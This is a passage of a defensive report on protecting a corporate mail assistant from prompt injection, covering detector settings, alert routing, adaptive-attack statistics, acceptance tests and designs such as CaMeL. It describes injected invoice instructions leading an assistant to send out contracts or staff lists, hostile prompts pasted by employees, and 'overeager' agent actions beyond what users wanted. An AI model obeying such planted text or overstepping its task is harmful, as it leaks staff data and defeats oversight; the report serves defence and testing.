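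Google's Model Armor also measures confidence, but its setting names run in the opposite direction from Bedrock's. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, "High" flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious. An administrator who moved from Bedrock to Model Armor and kept the setting "High" would go from the strictest filter to the most lenient. Google Cloud suggests starting at medium for injection and jailbreaks, and at high for its Gemini Enterprise product to avoid false positives. It says "Low and above" may suit injection detection if a missed attack would be critical.

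Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which monitors a customer's cloud systems, grades alerts in a way that comes closer to what a security team needs. According to Microsoft's *Understand security alerts*, the grade depends on the level of confidence in the finding and in the malicious intent behind the activity. A Medium alert means the activity is probably suspicious, and a Low alert means it may be harmless or a blocked attack.

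But Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* gives each type of alert a fixed grade. A jailbreak attempt is Medium whether or not the filter blocked it, although a blocked one could be Low under the general definition. An instruction in invisible characters is High. Credentials in a model's answer are Medium, even though Microsoft warns of severe consequences in the alert's description. An unusual tool call is only Low, presumably because most are harmless, but in the mail assistant one could be the first sign that contracts are leaving the company.

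| Scale | Quantity | What "High" means |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety, severity level | Harm in the content | The content is extreme |
| Azure AI Content Safety, threshold | Harm in the content | Flag only extreme content |
| Bedrock Guardrails, filter strength | Confidence | Block even on weak suspicion |
| Model Armor, confidence level | Confidence | Flag only near-certain violations |
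| Defender, alert grade | Mainly confidence, fixed for each type of alert | Events of this type are likely to be malicious |

None of these scales measures how much damage a particular agent could do with its current tools. The company has to add that itself, based on the list of tools the screen uses to choose an action.

It also has to make sure the detector has checked the item. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that with two of Bedrock's ways of calling a model, the attack filter checks only text inside special tags. The guide tells developers to put these tags around the user's input. If the mail assistant's developers did only that, the filter would never check the emails, and they would seem clean because none were flagged.

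### Who should receive which alert

An alert should go to someone who can do something about it.

| Recipient | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Whenever the screen withholds or changes something the task needs | What is missing, which answer it affects and how to ask for a review |
| Administrator of the assistant | In a daily summary, and at once if checks stop running or false flags jump | Counts by channel and group of senders, failed checks, and changes to settings |
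| Security team | Medium alerts in a queue, High within the hour, Critical by phone | The grade and the two figures behind it, the item's source, the assistant's tools, what it did after reading the item, and the quarantine number |

Logging is enough for a Low alert. The threatening email goes separately to the personnel department, because security analysts can't do much about it and don't need to read it.

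Defender can limit notifications to alerts at or above a chosen grade, a setting that iCompaas' *Ensure that 'Notify about alerts with the following severity (or higher)'* recommends switching on. If the company set it to High and relied on Microsoft's grades, nobody would get a notification about a strange tool call or a jailbreak that passed the filter, though both alerts would still be in the portal. The company should therefore apply its own grades before it sets a cut-off.

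*AI workload threat protection in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* shows an alert from Appel's own test. The incident description reports one blocked jailbreak attempt and names the model deployment and the Azure resource. The analyst can also open the prompt that triggered the alert. This is enough to locate an attack on a chatbot. If the target is an agent, the analyst first needs to know whether it did anything after reading the attacker's text.

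Vendors differ on whether to log the screened text. Cloudflare's firewall logs the result of each analysis but not the prompt, according to Radwan and Deschamps. This protects users' privacy, but an analyst can't tell from the log whether a flag was right. Model Armor stores nothing unless the customer turns on logging, and the log may then include parts of the text. For the mail assistant, the quarantine store already holds the full item, so the alert needs to include only the item's number.

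### Grouping the flags from one campaign

Suppose 40 employees receive differently worded invoices on the same morning, all containing instructions for the assistant to send contracts to the same outside address. An analyst would need more than three hours to handle the invoices separately, but might need only ten minutes to handle them as a group.

Defender sends its AI alerts to Microsoft's wider security portal. Microsoft's *AI threat protection* says teams can correlate them there with other alerts to see the full scope of an attack. The mail assistant's software can correlate alerts automatically by comparing the normalised text, the sender and the action that each email requests. The destination of the stolen data is often the best clue, because an attacker can easily reword an email but has to control the address that receives the data, and each new address takes some work to set up.

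The group takes the highest grade of any email in it, so that one email the assistant obeyed isn't overlooked among 39 that the screen withheld. The security team gets one alert when the group forms and another only if the grade rises or the emails start to request something else. Without that last condition, an attacker could hide a more serious request among many crude emails.

If an analyst confirms that a group of emails is an attack, the decision can apply to the whole group, because a mistake would at worst delay a harmless message a little longer. A decision to release should still apply only to exact copies of the file the analyst read.

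A group of alerts also helps the team find attacks that the screen missed. At an overall recall of 85.5%, 40 flagged emails would mean that the attacker sent about 47 and seven got through. The number missed could be zero or much higher, because emails in one campaign resemble each other and detectors tend to catch or miss them together. The analyst should search all mailboxes for the outside address and check what the assistant did after reading each match.

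### What Gemini and ChatGPT tell their users

When Google's assistant Gemini blocks or filters an answer because of malicious content, it warns the user with a yellow banner. The banner's "Learn more" link leads to a page in Google's help centre that explains how to report a deceptive email. Google says it tells users about attacks it has stopped so that they can watch out for similar ones.

If the mail assistant's answer leaves something out because an email was withheld, the notice should give the email's arrival time and the sender's address, with a button to request a review. The notice should appear outside the conversation. Otherwise the address, which the sender chose, would become part of the model's input.

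*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes how OpenAI has tried both user supervision and fixed limits in its browser. Watch Mode is meant to keep users aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites. In logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's account credentials, so an attacker who hijacks it can't use them. Willison complained at the launch that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". OpenAI has since explained more of its other defences, including its automated attacker, but his objection still applies to Watch Mode, because a person who has to watch every step saves little time by using an agent.

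Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026, doesn't depend on anyone watching. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026), it switches off certain tools that an attacker could use to steal data, regardless of what the model has read. Tech Digest's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode, elevated risk alerts to ChatGPT* reports that browsing uses only stored copies of web pages and that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This prevents an attacker from having the model send private data to a server as part of a web address. But a stored page can still contain an injection, which could lead the model to give the user a false answer.

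OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for users at higher risk. SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI unveils Lockdown Mode to counter prompt attacks* (2026) gives executives and security teams as examples, and reports that the mode was first available on plans for businesses, universities, healthcare and teachers. OpenAI also put "Elevated Risk" labels on some features of ChatGPT, Atlas and its programming agent, Codex. A label may help someone decide whether to turn a feature on, but it doesn't show whether a particular email is safe.

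### Approval fatigue

The best published figures on human approval come from Claude Code, whose users approved about 93% of permission requests. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers who could understand the requests, but users showed signs of fatigue within weeks.

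The approval rate doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, but a typical user had little reason to expect the next request to be dangerous. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have switched from checking each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Anthropic doubts that this will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

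Anthropic then put the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment, which cut permission requests by 84%. Inside it, Claude Code can read files and change those in its working folder without asking, but it can't use the network by default. The 84% measures the drop in interruptions, not any gain in security, and Anthropic doesn't report whether users examined the remaining requests more carefully.

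In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks actions in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Because of these misses, Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox. The 17% figure is weak evidence of how often auto mode misses injections, which are a different problem.

For the mail assistant, the recipient check can serve the same purpose as the sandbox, because it sets in advance which addresses the assistant may write to without asking. The assistant then asks the employee only a few questions, all about things the employee can judge, such as whether to delete a meeting.

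### Why users want a choice

People in the same company may need different levels of screening because they do different work. A security analyst receives examples of attacks all day, so a strict screen would withhold much of the mail the analyst needs. The payroll department gets more false flags than others because its genuine mail often contains requests for staff data. A director whom criminals are likely to target may prefer something like Lockdown Mode and accept the lost features. These people know more about their own work than the maintainers do, and every false flag takes up their time.

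But they know much less about the attacks. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that most people who download AI browsers don't understand what they are sharing, so they aren't "opting in knowingly". In Anthropic's exercise, an employee ran a hostile prompt because it looked like routine work. For Cowork, whose users mostly aren't programmers, Anthropic concluded that administrators should set a fixed limit wherever an approval requires expertise the typical user lacks.

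The second argument against choice is that other people bear much of the risk. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees and a stolen staff list harms them all equally. If M is 2,000 units for the whole company, each employee's share is only 2, while the employee who needs a withheld email bears the whole cost of a false flag, F = 1. By the earlier formula, the company should flag an item if

p > 1 / (1 + 2,000), or about 0.05%

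The employee, counting only their own losses, would flag it if

p > 1 / (1 + 2), or about 33%

So even an employee who fully understood the risk would choose a far weaker screen than the company needs. This argument is strongest for shared data. If the assistant could reach only the employee's own notes, the employee would bear nearly the whole loss and could reasonably choose the threshold.

### Settings with limits

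The company can meet most of these needs by letting employees make the screen stricter for themselves but not weaker. If the company ranks the settings by strictness, the screen applies either the company's minimum or the employee's choice, whichever is stricter.

| Setting | An employee may | Only an administrator may | Nobody may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Choose a stricter threshold for their own mail | Loosen it for a particular kind of mail | Turn off screening of outside data |
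| Tools | Remove tools, or use a mode that can only read | Add tools or approved recipients | Turn off the recipient check |
| Questions | Ask for more confirmations | Remove confirmations for a routine task | Let the assistant answer its own questions |
| Notices | Ask for more detail | Reduce notices about Low alerts | Hide the fact that an answer leaves something out |
| Records | See the flags on their own mail | Set how long the company keeps them | Turn off the log |

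An administrator who loosens a setting should record the reason and an end date, as the maintainers do for a temporary rule. For the security analyst, the administrator could relax the screen only for an assistant that can't access company records or send anything.

Employees' stricter settings can also burden other people. If a tenth of employees chose the low threshold, it would apply to about 100,000 items a day and add about 4,000 false flags in the first stage, of which about 80 would remain after the second. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take almost seven hours a day, and the company would catch less than one extra attack a day. The extra flags should therefore go to the employees who chose that threshold, not the security team.

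Google's Model Armor has both kinds of limit. Customers can't turn off its filter for child sexual abuse material. For other filters, an organisation can set a minimum, called a floor setting, and Model Armor then rejects any new or changed template that is less strict. But Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that a project within the organisation can replace the floor it inherits with its own or disable it. The minimum therefore holds only if the organisation restricts who may change floor settings in each project. Google Cloud has a special administrator role for this, which the organisation should give to very few people.

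"Nobody" isn't strictly accurate for the mail assistant either, because someone can always rewrite the software. The company should therefore offer no switch for the settings in the last column and require a second person to approve any change to that code. The assistant also shouldn't have a tool for changing its own settings, because an attacker could then send an email that persuades it to weaken the screen.

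Anthropic met this problem in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. A persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get that process to make an exception. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant exceptions. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program outside, because users couldn't get help from the agent when the virtual machine failed to start. The code the agent runs stays inside, under the same limits on files and network access.

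### Settling most of the 286 flags without a person

With these grades, groups and limits, the company can plan a day's review. Suppose the 286 flags divide as follows.

| Type of flag | Flags | What happens | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of items that a reviewer has already judged | 70 | The software repeats the decision | None |
| Items for tasks in which the assistant can only answer | 110 | The screen sanitises them and marks the gap, and employees ask for a review of 10 | 50 minutes |
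| Emails from six attack campaigns | 66 | An analyst judges each group in about ten minutes | 60 minutes |
| Everything else | 40 | An analyst judges each item | 200 minutes |
| Random check of the first two rows | 9 of the 180 | An analyst judges whether the software handled them correctly | 45 minutes |

The total is 355 minutes, or about six hours instead of 24, so one person can do it. The division is invented, and a company with fewer repeats would save less. The saving also depends on the rule that, without a person's approval, the software may withhold or sanitise an item but may release only an exact copy of something a person has released.

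The random check is needed because errors in the first two rows would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, a sanitised email might still contain part of the attack. Checking nine items a day covers 180 in a month of 20 working days. If the analyst finds no errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.65%, or about three items a day. A company that can't accept that many errors has to check a larger sample. At five minutes an item, doubling the sample would add 45 minutes a day.

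## Testing the whole pipeline and judging what it can guarantee

The mail assistant's screen now flags at least 367 of the maintainers' 400 stored attacks, or about 92%. That figure doesn't measure how safe the company's staff records are, because an attacker who fails with one email can write a different one.

### Why fixed sets of attacks flatter a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks that were written before the defence existed or that its developers have since studied. An adaptive attacker keeps changing the attack until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor. The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

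Bhagwatkar and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they tested their own cleaner in three rounds of increasing effort, using AgentDojo's Slack tasks. None of the standard attacks in the first round succeeded. More deceptive attacks in the second round raised the total success rate to 12.5%, and an attacker that knew the defence and could revise its attempts raised it to 30%. The attack success rate against PromptArmor, another defence that uses a language model to find and remove injections, rose from 8% to 75.5%.

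On the full AgentDojo suite with its standard attacks, the two defences had scored almost the same, at 0% for the cleaner and 0.47% for PromptArmor. A buyer couldn't have known from those scores that one would let through two and a half times as many attacks as the other when the attacks got harder. The comparison comes from the team that built the cleaner, so it needs independent confirmation, but the team had no motive to exaggerate the 30%.

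### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that some public test suites measure the wrong thing, even before anyone considers how weak their attacks are.

In several AgentDojo tasks, the attack text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts in a bill the user wants to pay, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Some success checks are also too rigid. One task asks the agent to send a colleague a summary, and the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. After the researchers corrected such faults, an undefended agent completed 72.2% of its tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

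Agent Security Bench inflates attack success by forcing the attacker's tools on the agent. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The benchmark's measure of useful work is also poor, because an agent can get a perfect score by calling every available tool in any order.

InjecAgent, a third suite, doesn't measure useful work, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench for security results and instead use a corrected version of AgentDojo with stronger attacks.

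These faults push the results in different directions. Forced tools make agents look more vulnerable than they are, while weak attacks make defences look stronger than they are. A company therefore can't correct a published score just by assuming it is too optimistic.

### The arithmetic of persistence

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

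1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Anthropic measured a success rate of about 0.1% for one attempt on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Rounding could explain why the measured rate is below 9.5%, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.05% would give 4.9% after 100 attempts.

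Rounding can't explain the larger gaps in other results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a Gray Swan benchmark for that model, and VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, covers newer models. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the success rate on one attempt.

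| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
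| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The rows come from different tests, so the table doesn't show how much the Claude models improved from one version to the next. The newer Gray Swan test uses 1,130 ready-made attacks, so its figures for 15 attempts don't apply to an attacker who adapts.

Repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose one in 75 attempts succeeds against 7.5% of targets, and no attempt succeeds against the rest. A single attempt on a random target then succeeds 0.1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on the same target succeeds is only 5.5%, because most targets can't be breached. An adaptive attacker also learns from each failure, which raises the success rate, but in these results the differences between targets seem to matter more.

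Anthropic's adaptive tests of Opus 5 show the same clustering. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If the successes had been spread at random, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in 13. In the screen-control test, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, so 100 attempts at it would almost certainly include a success.

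This makes an average success rate a poor guide for the mail assistant's company. If one routine task, such as processing invoices, is weak, an attacker who discovers this will keep attacking it, so the company needs to know the success rate in its worst scenario as well as the average.

Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Easier detection helps the mail assistant only if its alerts group the attempts and someone acts on them.

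The same model's resistance to attack can also vary widely by setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding test, while the screen-control attacks eventually succeeded in most cases. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a running collection of notes on his website, Willison describes a public challenge to extract a secret by emailing an agent that also used Opus 4.6. Around 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. This is encouraging for a mail assistant, but the challenge involved only one secret on one test system, and Willison still advises against using such an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage.

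### An acceptance test

The company therefore has to test its own assistant, with the screen, tools and alerts connected as they will be in use. The test runs on a copy of the assistant with fake records, and testers place each attack where an outsider could put it.

| Test | Traffic | What to measure | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 500 employee requests on stored mail without attacks, with the screen on and then off | Tasks completed and time taken | The screen lowers completion by more than 3 percentage points |
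| Known attacks | The 400 stored attacks, 20 runs each | Attacks that reach their goal | Data leaves the company in any run, or more than 1% of runs give a false answer |
| Persistent attackers | 60 scenarios mixed with ordinary mail, 100 attempts each | Scenarios with at least one success | Data leaves in any scenario, or answers are false in more than three |
| Hijacked assistant | A script that takes the model's place and tries every forbidden action | Actions that the tools carry out | Any forbidden action goes through |
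| Broken screen | Crashed detectors, time-outs and oversized files on every channel | Unchecked items that reach the model | Any unchecked item from outside gets through |
| Alerts | All successful attacks from the other tests | Time until the security team receives the right alert | Any Critical event fails to produce a phone call |

A scenario combines an employee's request, a channel and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the staff list through an attachment during an invoice run. The testers choose 100 attempts because a stranger can easily send 100 emails. The testers should include people as well as software, because Nasr and colleagues found in part of their study that automated attacks broke 69% of the cases, while human attackers collectively broke all of them. They should also know how the defences work, since the company can't count on keeping this secret.

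To avoid the faults that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found, the maintainers can place each attack next to the invoice details instead of overwriting them, let the assistant choose its own tools, and check whether it filed the right invoice with the right amount. They can also count completed tasks with and without attacks, so that a system can't pass by doing nothing.

The persistent attackers make 6,000 attempts, but attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count scenarios than attempts. If the attackers break none of the 60 scenarios, up to 4.9% of similar scenarios could still be breakable, at 95% confidence. To get that figure below 1%, the company would need to test 299 scenarios without a break.

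The same caution applies to the test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode. If the attacks were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. But they came from 72 scenarios, and counting each scenario once raises that limit to 4.1%. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In some runs, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down the malicious program. Willison accepts a reader's objection that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a hostile instruction. But the malicious program still ran, so a company should also test for damage caused in ways other than the attack it expects.

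The script in the hijacked-assistant test gives the strongest evidence in the table because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the testers are. It assumes that an attacker already controls the model and checks what the surrounding code allows. The script can miss a mistake in the code, but the code treats the same forbidden action the same way every time.

The company has to repeat the acceptance test when it changes the screen, the tools or the model. It needs new attempts from the persistent attackers each time, or the test will gradually become another fixed set.

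### What remains for the mail assistant

The two detection stages miss about 14.5 of the 100 attacks that arrive each day, or about 5,300 a year. How many of those succeed depends on how often the assistant follows the instructions they contain.

| Share of missed attacks that the assistant obeys | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 5 |
| 5% | About 265 |
| 35% | About 1,850 |

The 0.1% is the rate Anthropic reports for one attempt on Opus 4.7. The 5% is close to the rate it reports for 100 adaptive attempts, so using it for every missed email is pessimistic for a model of that quality. The 35% comes from the maintainers' own test of invoice 4471, in which the assistant obeyed the visible request in 7 of 20 runs. One invoice can't represent all attacks, but it shows that the company can't adopt the 0.1% just because its supplier published it.

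The estimate also assumes that attackers won't adapt to the screen. Before the classifier patch, the screen missed two-thirds of the variants of the invoice request. If all the attackers switched to another style that the screen misses as often, 67 attacks would reach the model each day instead of 14.5. If 5% of those succeeded, there would be about 1,200 successful attacks a year.

The recipient check makes these successes less harmful, though it doesn't stop false answers or messages to addresses that the company already trusts.

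### Why multiplying the layers understates the risk

The table multiplies the share of attacks that the screen misses by the share that the model obeys. This is correct only if the attacks that get past the screen are no more persuasive than the others. Suppose 90 of the day's attacks are crude and ten are careful.

| Type of attack | Number | Pass the screen | Share the model would obey | Successes a day |
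|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90 | 4.5 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| Careful | 10 | 10 | 45% | 4.5 |
| All | 100 | 14.5 | 5% on average | 4.5 |

The averages are still a 14.5% miss rate and a 5% obedience rate. Multiplying them gives 0.7 successes a day, or 265 a year. But the real total in this example is 4.5 a day, or about 1,650 a year, because the same careful emails defeat both layers.

Anthropic says in the Opus 5 system card that two of its layers, probes that inspect incoming data and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, "fail independently". They act at different points, so one mistake won't necessarily disable both. But their errors aren't necessarily statistically independent, and a single well-disguised attack could get past both.

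The card's figures show how much the value of an extra layer can vary. In the coding test, the probes cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by about two-thirds, from 0.56% to 0.18%, but for Claude Mythos 5 they cut the rate only from 0.45% to 0.41%. In the screen-control test with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 7.14% to 5.11%. In an earlier browser test with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic still called a rate of 1% a meaningful risk.

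Layers can work very well together. In the newer browser test, probes and action checks reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, and none succeeded against Opus 5. Even though attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios with Opus 5, the true share they could break might be as high as 2.3%. The company can find out what a layer adds only by testing it on attacks that beat the other layers.

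### When the user delivers the attack

All these estimates leave out attacks that arrive through an employee. In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, Claude sent out login details in 24 of 25 runs, and the detectors had nothing unusual to catch because the request came from the user.

Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. The exercise shows that a model's resistance to hostile web pages may offer no protection against this kind of attack. It used one prompt on one employee, so it doesn't show how often people fall for such emails.

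The mail assistant's recipient check would also fail, because it allows any address in the employee's request, and a pasted prompt would contain the attacker's address. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation. The network has to block the outgoing message whatever the user asked for, or the login details have to be stored where the agent can't read them.

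### The dispute over filters

OpenAI argues that screening and fast patching make attacks more difficult and expensive. It says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees hard, but it expects that finding new attacks early and fixing them quickly can materially reduce the risk, much as people keep online fraud in check without ending it.

Google's security staff differ in how they argue for defending Workspace. Gavish describes a continuous cycle of finding attacks and updating defences. Lidzborski (2026), who has worked on the security of Gemini in the same products, calls reactive filtering fundamentally futile, according to the conference abstract for *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed*. He argues for structural defences, including fixed control over the order of the agent's steps. His design still prepares inputs and cleans outputs, so he objects only to relying on filters.

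Willison, the best-known critic of filters, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. He says the same of 99% in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). If a defence against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would look for the cases it missed and soon find them.

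How much a filter helps depends largely on who is attacking. If criminals send the same crude email to thousands of companies, a filter that stops 95% of such emails prevents most of the harm, and those criminals have little reason to study one company's screen. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, even though their own attacks got past combinations of detectors. But someone who wants a particular company's staff list can keep trying. If each email has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%.

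A filter should also be compared with the realistic alternative, which is a person approving each action. In a study that Willison reports, Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands, which is much better but still lets 11% through. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it fits the evidence that people tire of reviewing approval requests.

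Willison prefers to limit what the agent can do. He calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The mail assistant has all three. Removing any one prevents the theft, and he thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict. He cites the rule, from a paper on design patterns for agents, that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

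Fixed limits can also have holes. Anthropic's Cowork proxy, for example, let files leave through an approved server. In July 2026, Willison described another case. Claude's chat service had strict rules about which web addresses it could open, but a researcher found a gap and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by removing one permission.

The two camps disagree less in practice than in their slogans. OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, which relies on fixed limits, and Willison agrees that training has made current models much harder to attack. They differ mainly on whether a company should give an agent dangerous powers when only a detector or the model's training is there to stop a stranger from exploiting them by email.

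### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is meant to keep an agent useful while preventing untrusted text from determining its actions. It builds on Willison's proposal to use two language models. A privileged model plans the work and never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

That division leaves a weakness. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find it there. Hostile text in the notes could make that model return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model would send the document to the attacker even though the hostile text never reached it. CaMeL addresses this by recording where every piece of data came from.

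For the morning's invoices, it would work as follows.

1. The privileged model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts the supplier, number, amount and due date from each one, and files them.
2. The quarantined model reads each email and fills in those four fields. It can't call any tools.
3. A special interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may see it, and anything computed from that value keeps the label.
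4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. For example, it may allow mail only to trusted addresses and ask the employee about any other.

The hidden paragraph in invoice 4471 could still influence the quarantined model. But the program has no step that searches staff records or sends mail, and the email cannot add one. The worst result would be a false value in one of the four fields, such as a wrong amount.

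*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains how CaMeL differs from a sandbox. If a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a hijacked agent can put private data in a plausible email. CaMeL can stop that email because it also checks where the contents and address came from. The paper also finds a limit to the guarantee. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

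Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, the attack success rate is 0%, but when nobody is attacking, the agent solves 53.6% of its tasks with CaMeL and 83.0% without a defence. They took CaMeL's figure from its developers' publication because they couldn't fully reproduce the results, so the two figures come from different experiments. CaMeL's figure also has a margin of almost ten percentage points either way, but even at the top of that range the loss is about 20 points, which is hard to call comparable.

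If the mail assistant lost tasks in the same proportion, it would fail at about a third of those it now completes. Some of this loss comes from the design, because when an employee writes "do what Bob asks in his email", the planner can't write steps that appear only in the email. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent. On two groups of AgentDojo tasks, it took 8,417 seconds, compared with 3,348 for Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence.

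CaMeL's developers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that someone has to write and update the policies, and that users may tire of approving exceptions. The design also trusts the user's request, so a pasted prompt like the one in Anthropic's exercise would go straight to the privileged model, which would write the theft into the program. Only a policy that forbids the transfer would stop the theft.

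### A guarantee for the staff records

The mail assistant's company can use the idea without adopting all of CaMeL. It can choose the loss it most wants to avoid and write a rule that prevents that loss whatever the model has read. To protect the staff records, ordinary code detects when the assistant opens them. It then blocks the assistant from sending or sharing anything outside the company, opening links or saving notes until the software has cleared the assistant's input and started a new task.

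This rule covers cases that the recipient check misses. The intruder who altered invoice 4471 controlled a real supplier's mailbox, so he could have asked for the staff list to be sent to an address the company already trusted. An employee could also paste in a hostile prompt. In both cases, the assistant might obey, but it couldn't send the records out.

If the code has no mistakes and covers every route by which data can leave, no staff lists will be stolen through the assistant, whether attackers hijack it five times a year or 1,850 times. The company can check much of this with the script that takes the model's place. The company can't make a similar promise about false answers, because the assistant has to read strangers' emails to summarise them. It still relies on the screen and the model to prevent those, and the estimates above still apply.

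The rule also blocks some legitimate work. The personnel department can no longer ask the assistant to send the updated staff list to the payroll provider each month, so someone has to attach the file by hand.
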